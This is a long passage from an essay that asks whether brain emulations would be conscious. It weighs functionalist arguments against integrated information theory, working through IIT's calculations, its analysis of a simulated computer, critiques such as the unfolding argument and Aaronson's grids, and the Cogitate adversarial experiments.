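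A zombie would also say it was conscious, so other humans' reports are not much better evidence of consciousness than an em's. But other humans have the same kind of brain as I do and acquired it in the same way, so theories that tie consciousness to organisation and theories that tie it to biology agree that they are conscious. The theories disagree about ems, and we can't tell from an em's reports which is right.

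An em's claim to be conscious is still better evidence than a chatbot's. A language model learns from human writing, so it could talk about feelings without having anything like the process that leads humans to talk about them. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* has a chapter on what he calls the mimicry argument against AI consciousness. Such an argument applies less obviously to an em, because an em reproduces the process inside the head as well as the talk.

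This suggests a better argument, and Karnofsky gives a version of it. Something in the brain causes people to say that they are conscious. If the brain's signals completely explain why people say this, the same explanation holds for ems. If consciousness were something beyond the signals, people would be talking about it only by luck. Hanson's info fundamentalism supports the same conclusion, because people can know that they feel only if the feeling helped to cause that knowledge.

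A doubter can answer by comparing the brain to a vending machine that accepts silver coins and steel tokens of the same weight. When somebody uses a silver coin, that coin makes the drink drop. Similarly, a person's report of a feeling may come from a neural event that is an experience, while an emulation's report comes from an event in a chip that isn't. People would then be right about their feelings, and not by luck. But the machine would have responded the same way to any coin of that weight, so it made no difference that the coin was silver. The doubter therefore has to say that the fact that pain hurts makes no difference to how we talk about it. Many people will find this harder to accept than conscious emulations, and I think it is the strongest consideration for functionalism.

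### The chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed an experiment in which surgeons replace parts of your brain with chips, one after another, while you introspect. If your experience stays as vivid as before, the chips can support consciousness. If you notice a decline, they can't, or not adequately. The test is appealing because you don't need a theory of consciousness to take it and only have to pay attention.

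A functional duplicate of a brain would pass a test based on its reports whether or not it was conscious. Chalmers wrote in 1995 that there was no point in performing his own switching experiment, because he knew he would report a constant shade of red. David Billy Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (2021), say that Schneider's chip test has an "audience problem". The people who want the test suspect that chips might not support experience, and that suspicion should also make them doubt the reports of someone whose brain is partly chips.

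We would learn a little more from a failed test. If a patient said that her vision was fading, the chips must have changed the signals that lead to speech, so they weren't duplicates. But we wouldn't know whether they had failed because of their material or because they did the neurons' job badly.

Returning to a biological body wouldn't reveal whether an upload had been conscious either. A commenter under *Philosophy Kills* put the chance that uploading makes a difference to experience at less than 5%, and thought he could reverse a mistake by returning to a body and recovering whatever he had missed as memories. But he would remember life as an upload as having felt like something, even if it hadn't.

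Chalmers predicts that partial uploading will convince most people that emulations can be conscious. Once people have friends and relatives with partly digital brains who behave normally, he thinks, calling these friends and relatives zombies will seem like calling people of another ethnicity zombies. He is probably right about what people will believe. The comparison is weaker as an argument that people with partly digital brains are conscious, because people of different ethnicities have the same kind of brain, and no serious theory implies that only some of them are conscious.

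### What philosophers think

The 2020 survey that Caviola and Saad cite gives some idea of how widely philosophers accept these arguments. It went to 7,685 academic philosophers, of whom 1,785 completed it. Roughly a thousand answered each question on consciousness and uploading.

| Question and answer | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Consciousness: functionalism | 33% |
| Consciousness: dualism | 22% |
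| Consciousness: identity theory (experiences are brain states) | 13% |
| Consciousness: panpsychism (mind is everywhere in nature) | 8% |
| Consciousness: eliminativism (it doesn't exist as usually conceived) | 5% |
| A digital emulation replaces your brain: you survive | 28% |
| A digital emulation replaces your brain: you die | 54% |
| Some future AI systems are conscious: accept | 39% |
| Some future AI systems are conscious: reject | 27% |

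The 33% figure for functionalism may underestimate support for the view that ems would be conscious. Organisational invariance is compatible with dualism, and Chalmers calls his own position "nonreductive functionalism" because it leaves open whether experience is anything more than organisation. A dualist who accepts organisational invariance thinks ems would be conscious but might not have chosen functionalism in the survey.

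The 54% also doesn't measure how many philosophers think that ems feel nothing, because the question was about survival. Someone can think that an em is conscious but is a different person, as an identical twin is. On a separate question, about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter, 40% thought that the traveller dies. Unlike uploading, teletransportation keeps the biology, so some of the 14-point difference probably comes from doubts about digital brains. The comparison is rough at best, because the two questions went to different numbers of people. Chalmers is inclined to think that he would survive a destructive upload but says that he would hesitate before having one.

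The best newer survey is Caviola and Saad's, which has an 88% median for brain simulations but an unusually sympathetic sample. *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2* covers an even less typical group. In it, 43% of respondents said they cared about the person they would be in 200 years, after a destructive upload, as much as about themselves today, which baffled the survey's author. The figure is weak evidence about whether ems would feel anything, but it suggests that some of the cryonics patients Hanson had in mind would readily volunteer to be uploaded.

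## Why does integrated information theory say that ems on digital computers feel nothing?

Integrated information theorists agree with Chalmers that causal organisation determines experience, so they can accept a version of premise 3. They deny premise 4, that a computer running the model has the brain's causal organisation, because they consider only the causal organisation of the hardware, which stays the same whatever program it runs.

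The psychiatrist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory (IIT) in 2004. According to the 2026 review *Integrated information theory*, it began as the hypothesis that every experience is a unified whole and one of a vast range of possible experiences, and that the brain activity behind it should share both features. It has since become a mathematical theory that applies, in principle, to any physical system. Its proponents revised the current version, IIT 4.0, in 2025.

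### From experience to physical requirements

Integrated information theory (IIT) starts from experience itself, whereas most theories of consciousness start from the brain or behaviour and look for whatever accompanies experience. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) begins with the claim that experience exists, which nobody can doubt without having the experience of doubting it. It then lists five properties that Albantakis and colleagues think every conceivable experience must have. For example, someone who wakes up in a white bedroom has an experience that is their own, that is specific (the wall is white, not green), that is a single whole, that leaves out the wall behind their head, and that has structure, such as a body lying on a bed. Albantakis and colleagues leave space, time and the sense of self off the list because people can conceive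 of experiences without them, and some people have such experiences through meditation or drugs.

Each property then becomes a requirement on physical systems. Albantakis and colleagues use "physical" in an unusual way, to mean having cause-effect power, the ability to affect things and be affected by them. An experimenter could in principle measure this power by putting the units of a system into every possible state and recording what happens next.

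| Property of every experience | Requirement on the physical system |
|---|---|
| Intrinsicality: it exists for whoever has it | The system must affect itself, not just its surroundings |
| Information: it is this experience and no other | Its current state must pick out a specific past state and a specific future state |
| Integration: it is one whole | It must do this as a whole, so that dividing it into parts loses something |
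| Exclusion: it has definite borders | It must consist of one definite set of units, at one level of detail |
| Composition: it has structure | Subsets of its units must have causes and effects of their own, which can overlap |

Albantakis and colleagues call the step from the left column to the right an inference to a good explanation, so a reader could accept every entry on the left and still doubt those on the right. They claim that the requirements on the right are both necessary and sufficient for consciousness, so anything that meets them would be conscious. The right column includes no requirement about neurons, life, intelligence or behaviour.

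The theory uses two numbers that people sometimes confuse. The first, φₛ ("small phi"), measures how unified a system is. To calculate it, a theorist cuts the system into parts by replacing some of its connections with random noise, then works out how much less the system's present state constrains its own past and future. The theory uses the cut that reduces this constraint least, relative to the number of connections the cut could sever, because a system is only as unified as its weakest join. If some cut doesn't reduce the constraint, φₛ is zero.

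Under the exclusion rule, when systems overlap, only the one with the highest φₛ is conscious. In one of Albantakis and colleagues' examples, three units form a small network. The first two units together have a φₛ of 0.17, all three have 0.13, and the first alone has 0.06. Only the pair counts as conscious, and the trio and the single unit don't have even fainter experiences. The set of units with the highest φₛ is called a complex, and a large system can contain many complexes that don't overlap. The same rule determines the level of detail. The units might be atoms, neurons or brain regions, and might change every microsecond or every second. The right choice is whichever gives the highest φₛ.

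Φ ("big phi") measures how much consciousness a complex has. Each subset of a complex's units may have a cause and an effect within the complex, which together make up a "distinction". Distinctions whose causes or effects overlap are linked by "relations". Φ is the total integrated information of the distinctions and relations. Their arrangement is supposed to explain what the experience is like, for example why a visual scene feels spread out in space.

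### Two units by hand

Suppose that units A and B can each be on or off. At every step A copies B's last state and B copies A's, and each copy comes out right three times in four. Both units are on now. The most likely next state is that both are on again, which has a probability of 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16. If the units had started in a random state, the probability would have been 1/4. The pair's current state therefore makes a difference to its next one, and IIT measures that difference as

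9/16 × log₂(9/16 ÷ 1/4) ≈ 0.66 ibits.

An ibit, or intrinsic bit, is a bit of information weighted by a probability.

Cutting the connection from B to A makes A follow a coin toss. The probability that both units are on at the next step then falls to 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, and the loss is 9/16 × log₂(9/16 ÷ 3/8) ≈ 0.33 ibits. Cutting both connections lowers the probability to 1/4 and loses 0.66 ibits. Both cuts lose 0.33 ibits per connection, and Albantakis and colleagues break such ties by using the cut with the larger total loss. Working backwards from the present state to the past gives the same figures because the example is symmetrical, so φₛ is 0.66 ibits. Neither unit affects itself directly, so each has a φₛ of zero alone, and the pair is a complex.

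If the connection instead runs only from A to B, B still copies A with the same reliability, but A comes on or goes off by coin toss, whatever B is doing. The probability that both are on next is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. Cutting from B to A leaves this probability at 3/8, because B has no effect on A. The loss is 3/8 × log₂(1) = 0, so φₛ is zero and the two units are not one system. Albantakis and colleagues' formula gives this result for any system in which some unit can't influence every other unit, even indirectly.

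B responds to A in the same way in both systems, so someone who recorded only that response couldn't tell them apart. Yet if IIT is right, the first pair has some minimal experience and the second has none. The published version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* generalises the point. A system whose connections all run one way has no φₛ, but such a system can reproduce the input-output behaviour of any system that has loops and discrete states. So any behaviour of a conscious system could also come from an unconscious one.

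The copying in this example is unreliable because perfect copying gives a disputed result. If each unit copied the other perfectly, the 2022 formulas would give the pair 2 ibits. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, argue that this is a mistake. A unit that always keeps its current state has only one possible future when left to itself, so it can't make a difference to itself. They therefore cap φₛ at a quantity called intrinsic differentiation, which is −log₂ of the probability of the selected state. For the unreliable pair the cap is about 0.83 ibits, so φₛ stays at 0.66. For the perfect pair it is zero, so φₛ falls from 2 to 0. A random system also scores zero, because it doesn't select any state. They calculate that a single unit that tends to keep its own state scores highest, at 0.427 ibits, when it does so about 74% of the time.

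### Four units and a computer that copies them

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), including Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch, applied IIT to a computer and to the system it simulates. The simulated system has four on-off units, P, Q, R and S, connected in loops. The computer has 117 units of the same kind and follows the stored-program (von Neumann) design of ordinary computers, in which a processor carries out instructions held in memory.

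Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, describe how the computer works. Four data registers hold the current states of P, Q, R and S, and the program encodes which state follows which. A multiplexer combines the current state with the program to find the next state. Buffer units hold that next state until a clock lets the data registers change. The computer takes eight updates to simulate each step of the target, after which the registers hold the states that P, Q, R and S would have. This match continues indefinitely.

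The target's four units form a single complex with a Φ of 391.25 ibits, according to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which reproduces the figure from Findlay and colleagues. Four units can reach a Φ that high because they have 15 subsets, each of which may have its own cause and effect, and any group of these may overlap. The computer as a whole has a φₛ of zero, so it is not a complex and has no Φ of its own. It breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6.

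Marshall and colleagues explain the break-up by bottlenecks, central components through which all causal influence has to pass. One-way influence also matters, as it did with A and B. In an ordinary computer the clock controls when the registers change, but the registers don't affect the clock, and a stored program affects the calculation but isn't affected by it. Any set of units that includes the clock and the registers can therefore be divided without losing any integrated information. The data registers do lie on a loop, since their current state helps determine their next one, but that loop runs through the multiplexer, which is a bottleneck. The small clusters of units that affect one another directly are more unified than anything larger that contains them, so exclusion leaves only the clusters.

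Findlay and colleagues then changed the target to a different four-unit system, W, X, Y and Z, which follows a simple rule called Rule 110. The target's cause-effect structure changed substantially, but the computer, now running a different program, had much the same small, simple structures as before. One would expect this if a program is a pattern of ons and offs in memory, because loading a new one changes the states of some units but not the wiring. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) makes the general claim a little more cautiously, saying that a physical computer would "likely" break down into many parts whatever software it runs.

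Applying this result to a real computer running a real brain requires extrapolation. Marshall and colleagues argue that the computer could be enlarged to simulate any system to any accuracy, and the features that break it up would remain. This is plausible for machines that keep the same design, but nobody has calculated φₛ for a commercial chip. Even the 117-unit computer has about 1.7 × 10³⁵ subsets of units, and the calculation was feasible partly because the bottlenecks allow shortcuts. Findlay and colleagues are careful about brains, writing that a computer could simulate our behaviour without our experience, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain".

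The 2025 revision also creates a problem for the published comparison. P, Q, R and S are deterministic, so their next state is always certain. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026), which uses the revised measure, notes that such a system can be highly sensitive to cuts and still have no intrinsic differentiation. By the new formula, the four-unit target therefore also has a φₛ of zero, and at this level of detail it is no more conscious than the computer. This doesn't help ems, because the revision doesn't make the computer any more conscious. But the comparison should be repeated with noisy units before anyone relies on the contrast between 391 and 6. Marshall and colleagues propose, as future work, adding randomness to both the target and the simulator.

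### Could the emulated neurons count instead?

IIT doesn't require the units of a conscious system to be tiny. Its proponents are willing to treat a neuron as one unit, though it consists of an enormous number of molecules. So a functionalist could say that Findlay and colleagues analysed the computer at the wrong level, and that they would have found the brain's organisation if they had treated each emulated neuron as a unit. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that Chalmers has asked on social media why a von Neumann computer can't be conscious according to IIT.

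Marshall and colleagues say that the computer still fails to match the target when they group its parts into larger units. They again attribute this partly to the bottlenecks, and partly to the fact that the larger units IIT permits don't correspond to the units that matter for the simulation. In IIT, a set of parts counts as one unit only if it is more integrated as a whole than any smaller set within it. Albantakis and colleagues say that without this rule one could "make something out of nothing", since a theorist could assemble a highly integrated system on paper from pieces that don't hold together.

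A living neuron presumably counts as a unit, because its parts affect one another constantly. An emulated neuron in an ordinary computer consists of some memory cells and the processor that updates them. The memory cells affect one another only through the processor, so they are hardly a unit by themselves. Including the processor in the unit doesn't help much if thousands of other emulated neurons use it too, because it can't be part of all of them at once. And if a whole computer has a φₛ of zero while its fragments have a higher one, the computer can't count as a unit either.

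IIT does not count the emulated organisation because of its rule about which units are real, and this rule is where it differs from functionalism. The numbers in an em's memory depend on one another in the way that Chalmers's definition of organisation requires. Integrated information theorists reply that this dependence belongs to the hardware, and that calling the numbers "neurons" reflects how we interpret the machine. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) summarises their position as the claim that consciousness depends on what a system is in causal terms rather than on what it does. Two systems can even go through the same overall states and differ in φₛ. Chalmers could accept this, because his principle requires the parts to correspond too.

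An integrated information theorist could accept Chalmers's gradual replacement of neurons with chips in the skull if each chip held together as a unit and affected the others as the neurons did. The rule about units would exclude the later step, in which shared processors replace the chips.

The theory also conflicts with Hanson's view that what we feel is signals. Marshall and colleagues say that silent neurons that could fire still contribute to consciousness, while neurons that someone has prevented from firing do not. If IIT is right, a brain in which every neuron happened to be silent might still have an experience. Hanson gives the example of a brain whose signals stop and start again. On his view, the person presumably feels nothing during the pause, but under IIT the answer would depend partly on whether the neurons could still have fired.

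### Tononi and Koch on simulated brains

In *Consciousness* (2015), Tononi and Koch argue that software would not be conscious even if it reproduced a person's behaviour and the biophysics of the neurons and synapses in the relevant part of their brain. They recognise that the functionalist's case is strongest here, because all the relevant roles are present, but they reject it on the grounds that a brain is real while a simulated one is only virtual. They compare consciousness to mass, which bends space-time, and point out that a computer simulation of a giant star does not bend space-time around the machine.

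Tononi and Koch add that the computer running the simulation is just as real as the brain. They accept that computers have causes and effects, so finding out whether a machine is conscious means analysing its own cause-effect power. The star comparison illustrates their position but doesn't independently support it. It has the same form as the simulated rainstorm that isn't wet, and Chalmers's answer that a simulated computer really does compute applies again. The two sides disagree about whether consciousness is more like mass or more like computing.

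Tononi says in Closer To Truth's *Tononi's Integrated Information Theory* that simulation is "not the real thing". Koch predicts in the abstract of his CBMM talk, *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test*, that conventional computers will be able to simulate human-level behaviour but "will not experience anything". Nautilus' *What Counts as Consciousness* describes him as deeply sceptical that we can upload our minds. An interviewer for Communications of the ACM asked a defender of the theory whether a supercomputer simulating a brain in full biological detail would be conscious. The defender said no, explaining that "its integrated information is minute" whether the machine simulates the weather, plays poker or simulates a brain.

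"Minute" is slightly more than zero. The published version of IIT 4.0 likewise says that computers would emulate human functions "without experiencing anything, or at least anything resembling" what each of us experiences. The qualification is needed because fragments of a computer can have a small Φ, and the theory implies that anything with a Φ above zero has some experience. But these fragments would not be ems. Findlay and colleagues found much the same fragments when the computer ran a different program, so whatever a fragment might feel would have little to do with whether the em on the machine was on holiday or being tortured. For Hanson's purposes, the theory implies that nothing in the computer experiences the em's life.

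### The hardware in Hanson's scenario

Hanson expects that em hardware will probably be digital, highly parallel and specialised for emulation. The 117-unit computer is digital but neither parallel nor specialised, so it isn't obvious how much of the theory's conclusion applies to his ems.

If IIT is right, the program has no bearing on whether an em is conscious, whatever hardware it runs on. Making an emulation more accurate changes only the program and what it computes, so it doesn't bring the em any closer to consciousness. Even if researchers modeled every molecule in the brain, an em running on the same chips would still feel nothing. What the em says about its feelings and how well it does its job are also irrelevant.

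Under the 2025 revision, reliability would also count against digital chips. Engineers design them so that the same inputs almost always produce the same outputs. By Mayner and colleagues' formula, a memory bit that keeps its value with one failure in a million has a φₛ of about 0.0000014 ibits, compared with a maximum of 0.427 for a noisier bit. Emulation software often includes random noise, but this usually wouldn't raise φₛ, because computers usually generate their "random" numbers with a deterministic procedure. The argument is less secure for larger units. Mayner and colleagues point out that grouping parts together can introduce new uncertainty, for example because many detailed states of the parts correspond to one state of the whole. A chip might then be less deterministic at a coarser grain than bit by bit.

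Parallel hardware weakens the argument from bottlenecks, perhaps considerably at the speeds Hanson has in mind. If an emulation updates each neuron every tenth of a millisecond of subjective time, an em running at 1,000 times human speed needs 10 million updates per neuron per second. A processor with a billion cycles per second then has only 100 cycles per update. That is hardly enough for a neuron with thousands of synapses, so the typical em would probably need at least one processor for every neuron. An em at human speed needs only 10,000 updates per neuron per second, so one processor could update many neurons in turn. The hardware of a typical worker might therefore resemble a brain more than the hardware of a slow retiree.

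Even so, each of the typical worker's processors would be a small computer with a clock and a memory, and the rule about units would apply. If the processor that stands in for a neuron has a φₛ of zero as a whole, 86 billion of them don't add up to a conscious system with neurons as its units. The processors would also have to exchange messages, and if these pass through shared switches, the switches are bottlenecks too. Engineers could remove some of these obstacles with specialised circuits, either by building the neuron model directly into the hardware, without a stored program, or by giving each processor its own physical links to many others. The φₛ of such a machine would depend on details that Hanson doesn't specify and nobody has analysed.

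Copying ems makes it harder to run them on hardware laid out like a brain. In Hanson's economy, people save ems, move them between cities and load them onto whatever hardware is for rent, so each em's connections have to be stored as data that any suitable machine can read. Integrated information theory is about connections between physical parts, and a list of connections in memory isn't a physical connection. Since 1,000 clans do most of the work, a factory could perhaps make chips wired like one popular worker, but an em's connections change as it learns. Chips with adjustable physical connections might get around this, but buyers would have no economic reason to prefer them if they cost more, because the work would be the same.

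IIT allows a machine to be conscious if its physical architecture is enough like a brain's, and *What we are is more than what we do* gives the example of a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one. Neuromorphic chips are the usual candidates, and Koch's talk abstract says that building human-level consciousness requires them. Marshall and colleagues are less certain. They propose to analyse a model of such a chip while it simulates another system, and think the chip might have little cause-effect power, a rich causal structure unrelated to the simulated system's, or one that matches it. In the second case, the hardware running an em economy would have experiences, but not the ones the ems report.

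These chips will also be harder to analyse than the 117-unit computer. They lack the bottlenecks that made that calculation manageable, so researchers must search through all the cuts and subsets. Integrated information theorists can therefore more easily show that conventional computers score low than that any particular brain-like machine scores high.

Even on highly integrated hardware, an em might not be a separate conscious being. Under the theory's exclusion postulate, it would have its own experience only if the part of the machine that runs it had a higher φₛ than any overlapping part. If engineers packed two ems into one tightly connected block, the whole block might have a higher φₛ than either half. According to the theory, the block would then be one conscious being, even though it ran two ems.

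## How far can integrated information theory's verdict be trusted?

If integrated information theory (IIT) is true, a brain emulation on an ordinary computer feels nothing, and nobody could discover this by talking to it. Some critics think no experiment could support a theory like this. Others think it gives absurd answers about much simpler machines. Still others accept that it describes human brains but doubt that it extends to computers.

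### Unfolding a loop

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues published the "unfolding argument" against IIT and similar theories. It relies on the fact, which IIT's proponents accept, that a network with loops has a counterpart without loops that behaves the same way.

An engineer is designing a lamp with a push button. Ten times a second, a circuit checks the button and toggles the lamp if someone is pressing it. She could build the circuit from a single unit that stores whether the lamp is on by feeding its state back into itself. She could also use a row of units, one for each check. The first unit handles the first check and passes its result to the second, which combines it with the second reading of the button, and so on down the row.

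Suppose the lamp is off at first, and in four checks the button is pressed, not pressed, pressed and pressed. The looped unit goes on, on, off, on. The four units in the row also end up on, on, off and on, each holding the looped unit's state at one moment. The two circuits produce the same states for all 16 possible sequences. If the looped unit sometimes produces errors, the units in the row can produce errors with the same statistics.

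IIT assigns the two circuits different values of φₛ. While nobody presses the button, the looped unit tends to keep its own state, and its φₛ is above zero as long as it sometimes fails to do so. In the row, influence runs only one way, so the row's φₛ is zero. The row needs enough units to last the whole session, which means 36,000 for an hour, but every experiment ends, so a long enough row always exists.

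A brain can be unfolded in the same way, with a complete set of neurons for each time step. With 86 billion neurons and steps of a tenth of a millisecond, one subjective hour of an em's life would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ units. Nobody would build this, but the argument requires only that it be possible.

Experimenters judge whether someone is conscious from what that person says or does. The looped network and its unfolded twin say and do the same things, so an experimenter who trusts the networks' reports must conclude that IIT is wrong about the twin, while one who doesn't trust them loses the evidence that would have supported the theory. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) describes this as a problem for any theory that ties consciousness to a particular causal structure regardless of outward behavior. SelfAwarePatterns' *The unfolding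 argument* (2019) notes that this includes recurrent processing theory, on which consciousness requires feedback between brain areas.

Integrated information theorists reply that they test the theory on people, whose consciousness nobody in the debate doubts. If integrated information rises and falls with experience in people, they can apply the theory to other systems, as physicists apply laws tested on Earth to the inside of a star. They need not trust the unfolded twin's reports, any more than they would trust a recording of someone saying "I'm in pain".

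This is a good answer to the charge that the theory can't be tested at all, but it is less help with ems. Physicists have no rival laws that agree with theirs on Earth and disagree inside stars, whereas functionalists can explain the same human data and expect ems to be conscious. Dreamless sleep changes both the integration in a person's brain and nearly everything the brain does, so the human data don't show which change matters. In 2021, Doerig, Michael Herzog and Aaron Schurger also denied that first-person experience can rescue theories like IIT from the argument.

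The unfolding argument doesn't help functionalists much either, because if matching reports can't show that only one of two systems is conscious, they can't show that both are. Chalmers's principle doesn't cover the unfolded twin, because a row of units that each act once has a different causal organisation from a single unit that acts many times. So someone who accepts his principle could agree with Tononi that the twin feels nothing and still think that an ordinary em, whose memory is updated in a loop, is conscious.

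### Conscious grids

In his 2014 blog post *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson looked for simple machines that would be conscious if the theory were true. One of them transforms a list of numbers with the kind of arithmetic that DVD players use to correct errors. A tiny version has two numbers, *x* and *y*, each from 0 to 4. At each step it replaces them with *x* + *y* and *x* + 2*y*, subtracting 5 until each result is back in that range, so 3 and 4 become 2 and 1. Changing either number changes both results. Aaronson's machine does this with a much longer list, so that every large group of results depends heavily on every large group of inputs.

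By the definition of Φ that Aaronson used, the machine's Φ is half of all the information it holds. He calculated that with about 10¹⁴ numbers, which he thought existing computers could handle, its Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain. (To get a definite answer, he first had to make the machine less integrated, because every way of dividing the original gave an equally good minimum. He took this as a sign that the definition was fragile.)

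One could object that real logic gates connect to only a few others. Aaronson replied that a network can spread information widely even if each gate has only about three connections. He answered the objection that his machine has no feedback by saying that one can feed its results back in as the next inputs.

Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me* reports that Tononi accepted that a large network of XOR gates would be conscious, and that even a flat square grid of them would be. An XOR gate is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The Φ of such a grid grows roughly with the square root of the number of gates, so a hundred times as many gates give about ten times the Φ, and a big enough grid would have a higher Φ than any brain. A single row of gates has a tiny Φ however long it is.

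Tononi's first defence was that science often overturns common sense, as it did the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. Aaronson answered that we need some clear cases to know what a theory is about. If a new kind of thermometer showed that boiling water is colder than ice, we would conclude that it wasn't measuring heat. In his view, the clear cases for consciousness include people, who have it, and DVD players, which don't.

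Tononi also asked his readers to stare at a blank wall. Their experience contains places that are near or far, left or right, above or below, so it isn't empty. He argued that something physical must have this structure and that a grid does. Aaronson replied that a person's experience of seeing a wall doesn't imply that the wall itself is conscious.

Aaronson's best reply concerns the cerebellum, which has about 69 billion neurons to the cortex's 16 billion. Tononi cited the cerebellum as evidence for IIT because it is poorly integrated and removing it hardly affects consciousness. But Aaronson asked how Tononi knew that the cerebellum had no separate experience of its own. Tononi called it largely uncontroversial that consciousness does not depend on the cerebellum, yet he refused to let common sense count against a conscious grid. Testing IIT on people raises the same problem, because researchers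 have to decide which parts and states of the brain are unconscious before they can check the theory's predictions.

Even so, Aaronson's grid shows at most that a high Φ isn't enough for consciousness. The theory's conclusion that ems feel nothing depends instead on the claim that nothing can be conscious without integrated information, and Aaronson allowed that a large Φ might be one necessary condition among many. A reader could therefore agree with Aaronson that the grid isn't conscious and with Tononi that ems aren't either. But integrated information theorists derive both the sufficiency and the necessity of integrated information from the same axioms, so anyone who thinks the axioms give the wrong answer about the grid has less reason to trust them about ems.

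Under the 2025 revision of the theory, a group of perfectly reliable gates has a φₛ of zero, so a noiseless grid would no longer count as conscious at that level of detail. The disagreement remains, because Tononi based his blank-wall argument on how a grid is connected, not on how reliable its gates are.

### From axioms to hardware

Aaronson was less sure of the theory's postulates (its requirements on physical systems) than he was that he is conscious and his toaster isn't. He also couldn't find a derivation of Φ from the postulates in the papers he read, and he asked why the formula kept changing if the postulates determined it. It has since changed again, in IIT 4.0 and the 2025 revision.

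Criticism also comes from researchers sympathetic to the theory. In the 2026 review *Integrated information theory*, Adam Barrett, Anil Seth and colleagues defend the theory against several misunderstandings and praise its approach as creative. Yet they write that one axiom, exclusion, is not obvious from introspection, though they find it reasonable. The theory derives from this axiom the rule that only one of several overlapping systems is conscious. Without that rule, consciousness in the fragments of a computer would not rule out consciousness at the level of the emulated neurons, although those neurons would still have to pass the theory's test for genuine units.

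The axiom of integration is much easier to accept, but it can be true without implying anything about hardware. Suppose a man at a basketball game sees the bright uniforms and feels his headache in a single experience. A functionalist could explain this unity by how the man's brain uses the information. The man can compare the two, remember them together and mention both in one sentence, and an em of him could do the same. IIT instead requires a physical system that would lose some of its causal power over itself however it was divided. That may be the right explanation, but introspection doesn't favour it over the functionalist's, and the verdict on ems depends on which is right.

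The two sides also disagree about the level at which to describe a computer. *From cacophony to hierarchy* distinguishes the abstract algorithm a machine runs from the machine's own causal structure, and places IIT at the second level. Recurrent processing theory could belong at either. If the feedback it requires can be algorithmic, an em has it, because the program simulates neurons that signal back and forth. If the feedback has to be physical, the em may lack it, for much the same reasons as under IIT.

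IIT's rule about units also allows some higher-level descriptions. Experiments on people might help establish whether the right units in a brain are single neurons or groups of them, and whether the right time step is a millisecond or a tenth of a second. But they can't show whether a simulated neuron counts as a unit, because human brains contain no simulated neurons.

Barrett and colleagues also point out that Φ isn't well defined for real physical systems and that nobody has calculated it for one. Researchers have so far computed only proxies, which are not approximations to Φ but different quantities that they expect to behave similarly. The review adds that the theory would need reformulating in terms of continuous fields to fit with fundamental physics. Findlay and colleagues' result for the 117-unit computer is therefore about an idealised diagram of gates. Real transistors also affect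 their neighbours through heat and stray electric fields, and a reformulated theory might have to count these influences. Counting them seems unlikely to strengthen the case that ems are conscious, since stray fields have little to do with what an em is thinking, but the possibility makes a real chip's score harder to predict.

### Experiments on people

The best-known evidence inspired by IIT comes from experiments that stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record its electrical response. In awake people, the response spreads across the cortex and differs from place to place. In deep sleep and under anaesthesia, it stays near the site of the pulse and looks much the same everywhere. The perturbational complexity index, a score based on these responses, is reliably lower in these unconscious states, as IIT predicts, and doctors have used it to assess patients with brain injuries.

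Barrett and colleagues find these results encouraging but don't consider them a strong test. They distinguish "strong" IIT, which identifies consciousness with the theory's quantities in every physical system, from "weak" IIT, which looks for measures that go with consciousness in particular experimental settings. The results fit both versions equally well. They arguably also fit global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), according to which we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, especially through the prefrontal cortex. A good em would reproduce that broadcasting, so it would be conscious on the usual, functional reading of GNWT.

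The two theories have been compared in an "adversarial collaboration", in which proponents of both, including Tononi and Koch, agreed in advance on what would count against them. Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. The group, called the Cogitate Consortium, reported the results in *Nature* in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025).

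Of the study's 256 participants, 120 had functional MRI scans and 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. They all saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, shown in different orientations for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, while watching for a few target images. The images were easy to see, so the researchers could not blame weak signals if a prediction failed.

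| Prediction | Result for IIT | Result for GNWT |
|---|---|---|
| 1: where the brain holds the contents of experience | Passed: the back of the cortex held both category and orientation, and adding prefrontal data didn't help | Mixed: prefrontal cortex held category, but orientation showed up only weakly and only in MEG |
| 2: how the brain maintains an experience | Passed the agreed criteria: some activity at the back lasted as long as the image | Failed: prefrontal cortex responded when an image appeared, but not as predicted when it vanished |
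| 3: which areas synchronise | Failed: no sustained synchrony within the back of the cortex | Failed on the agreed measure, though a later exploratory measure fitted the prediction |

The predictions that IIT passed gave it only modest support. The consortium had classed the first as non-critical for IIT, because the theory concerns a network's power over itself, not what an outside observer can decode from it. On the second, only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex tracked how long the image lasted. Information about a face's orientation faded after half a second, although participants could presumably still see which way it was facing.

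The failure on the third prediction is more serious. IIT predicted sustained high-frequency synchrony between early visual areas and the areas that respond to faces or objects. Using the agreed measure, the study found only brief, low-frequency synchrony, mostly explained by the brain's initial response to the image. Ferrante and colleagues call this the most direct challenge to IIT. They acknowledge that the electrodes may have missed something, since only 12 were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex, but they think their study tested the prediction under the best conditions so far.

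None of this tests what IIT implies about computers. Ferrante and colleagues write that the mathematical core of both theories is hard to test directly, so they tested proposals about where and how the brain implements each theory. They also foresaw that theorists might respond to bad results by changing the proposed implementation and keeping the core.

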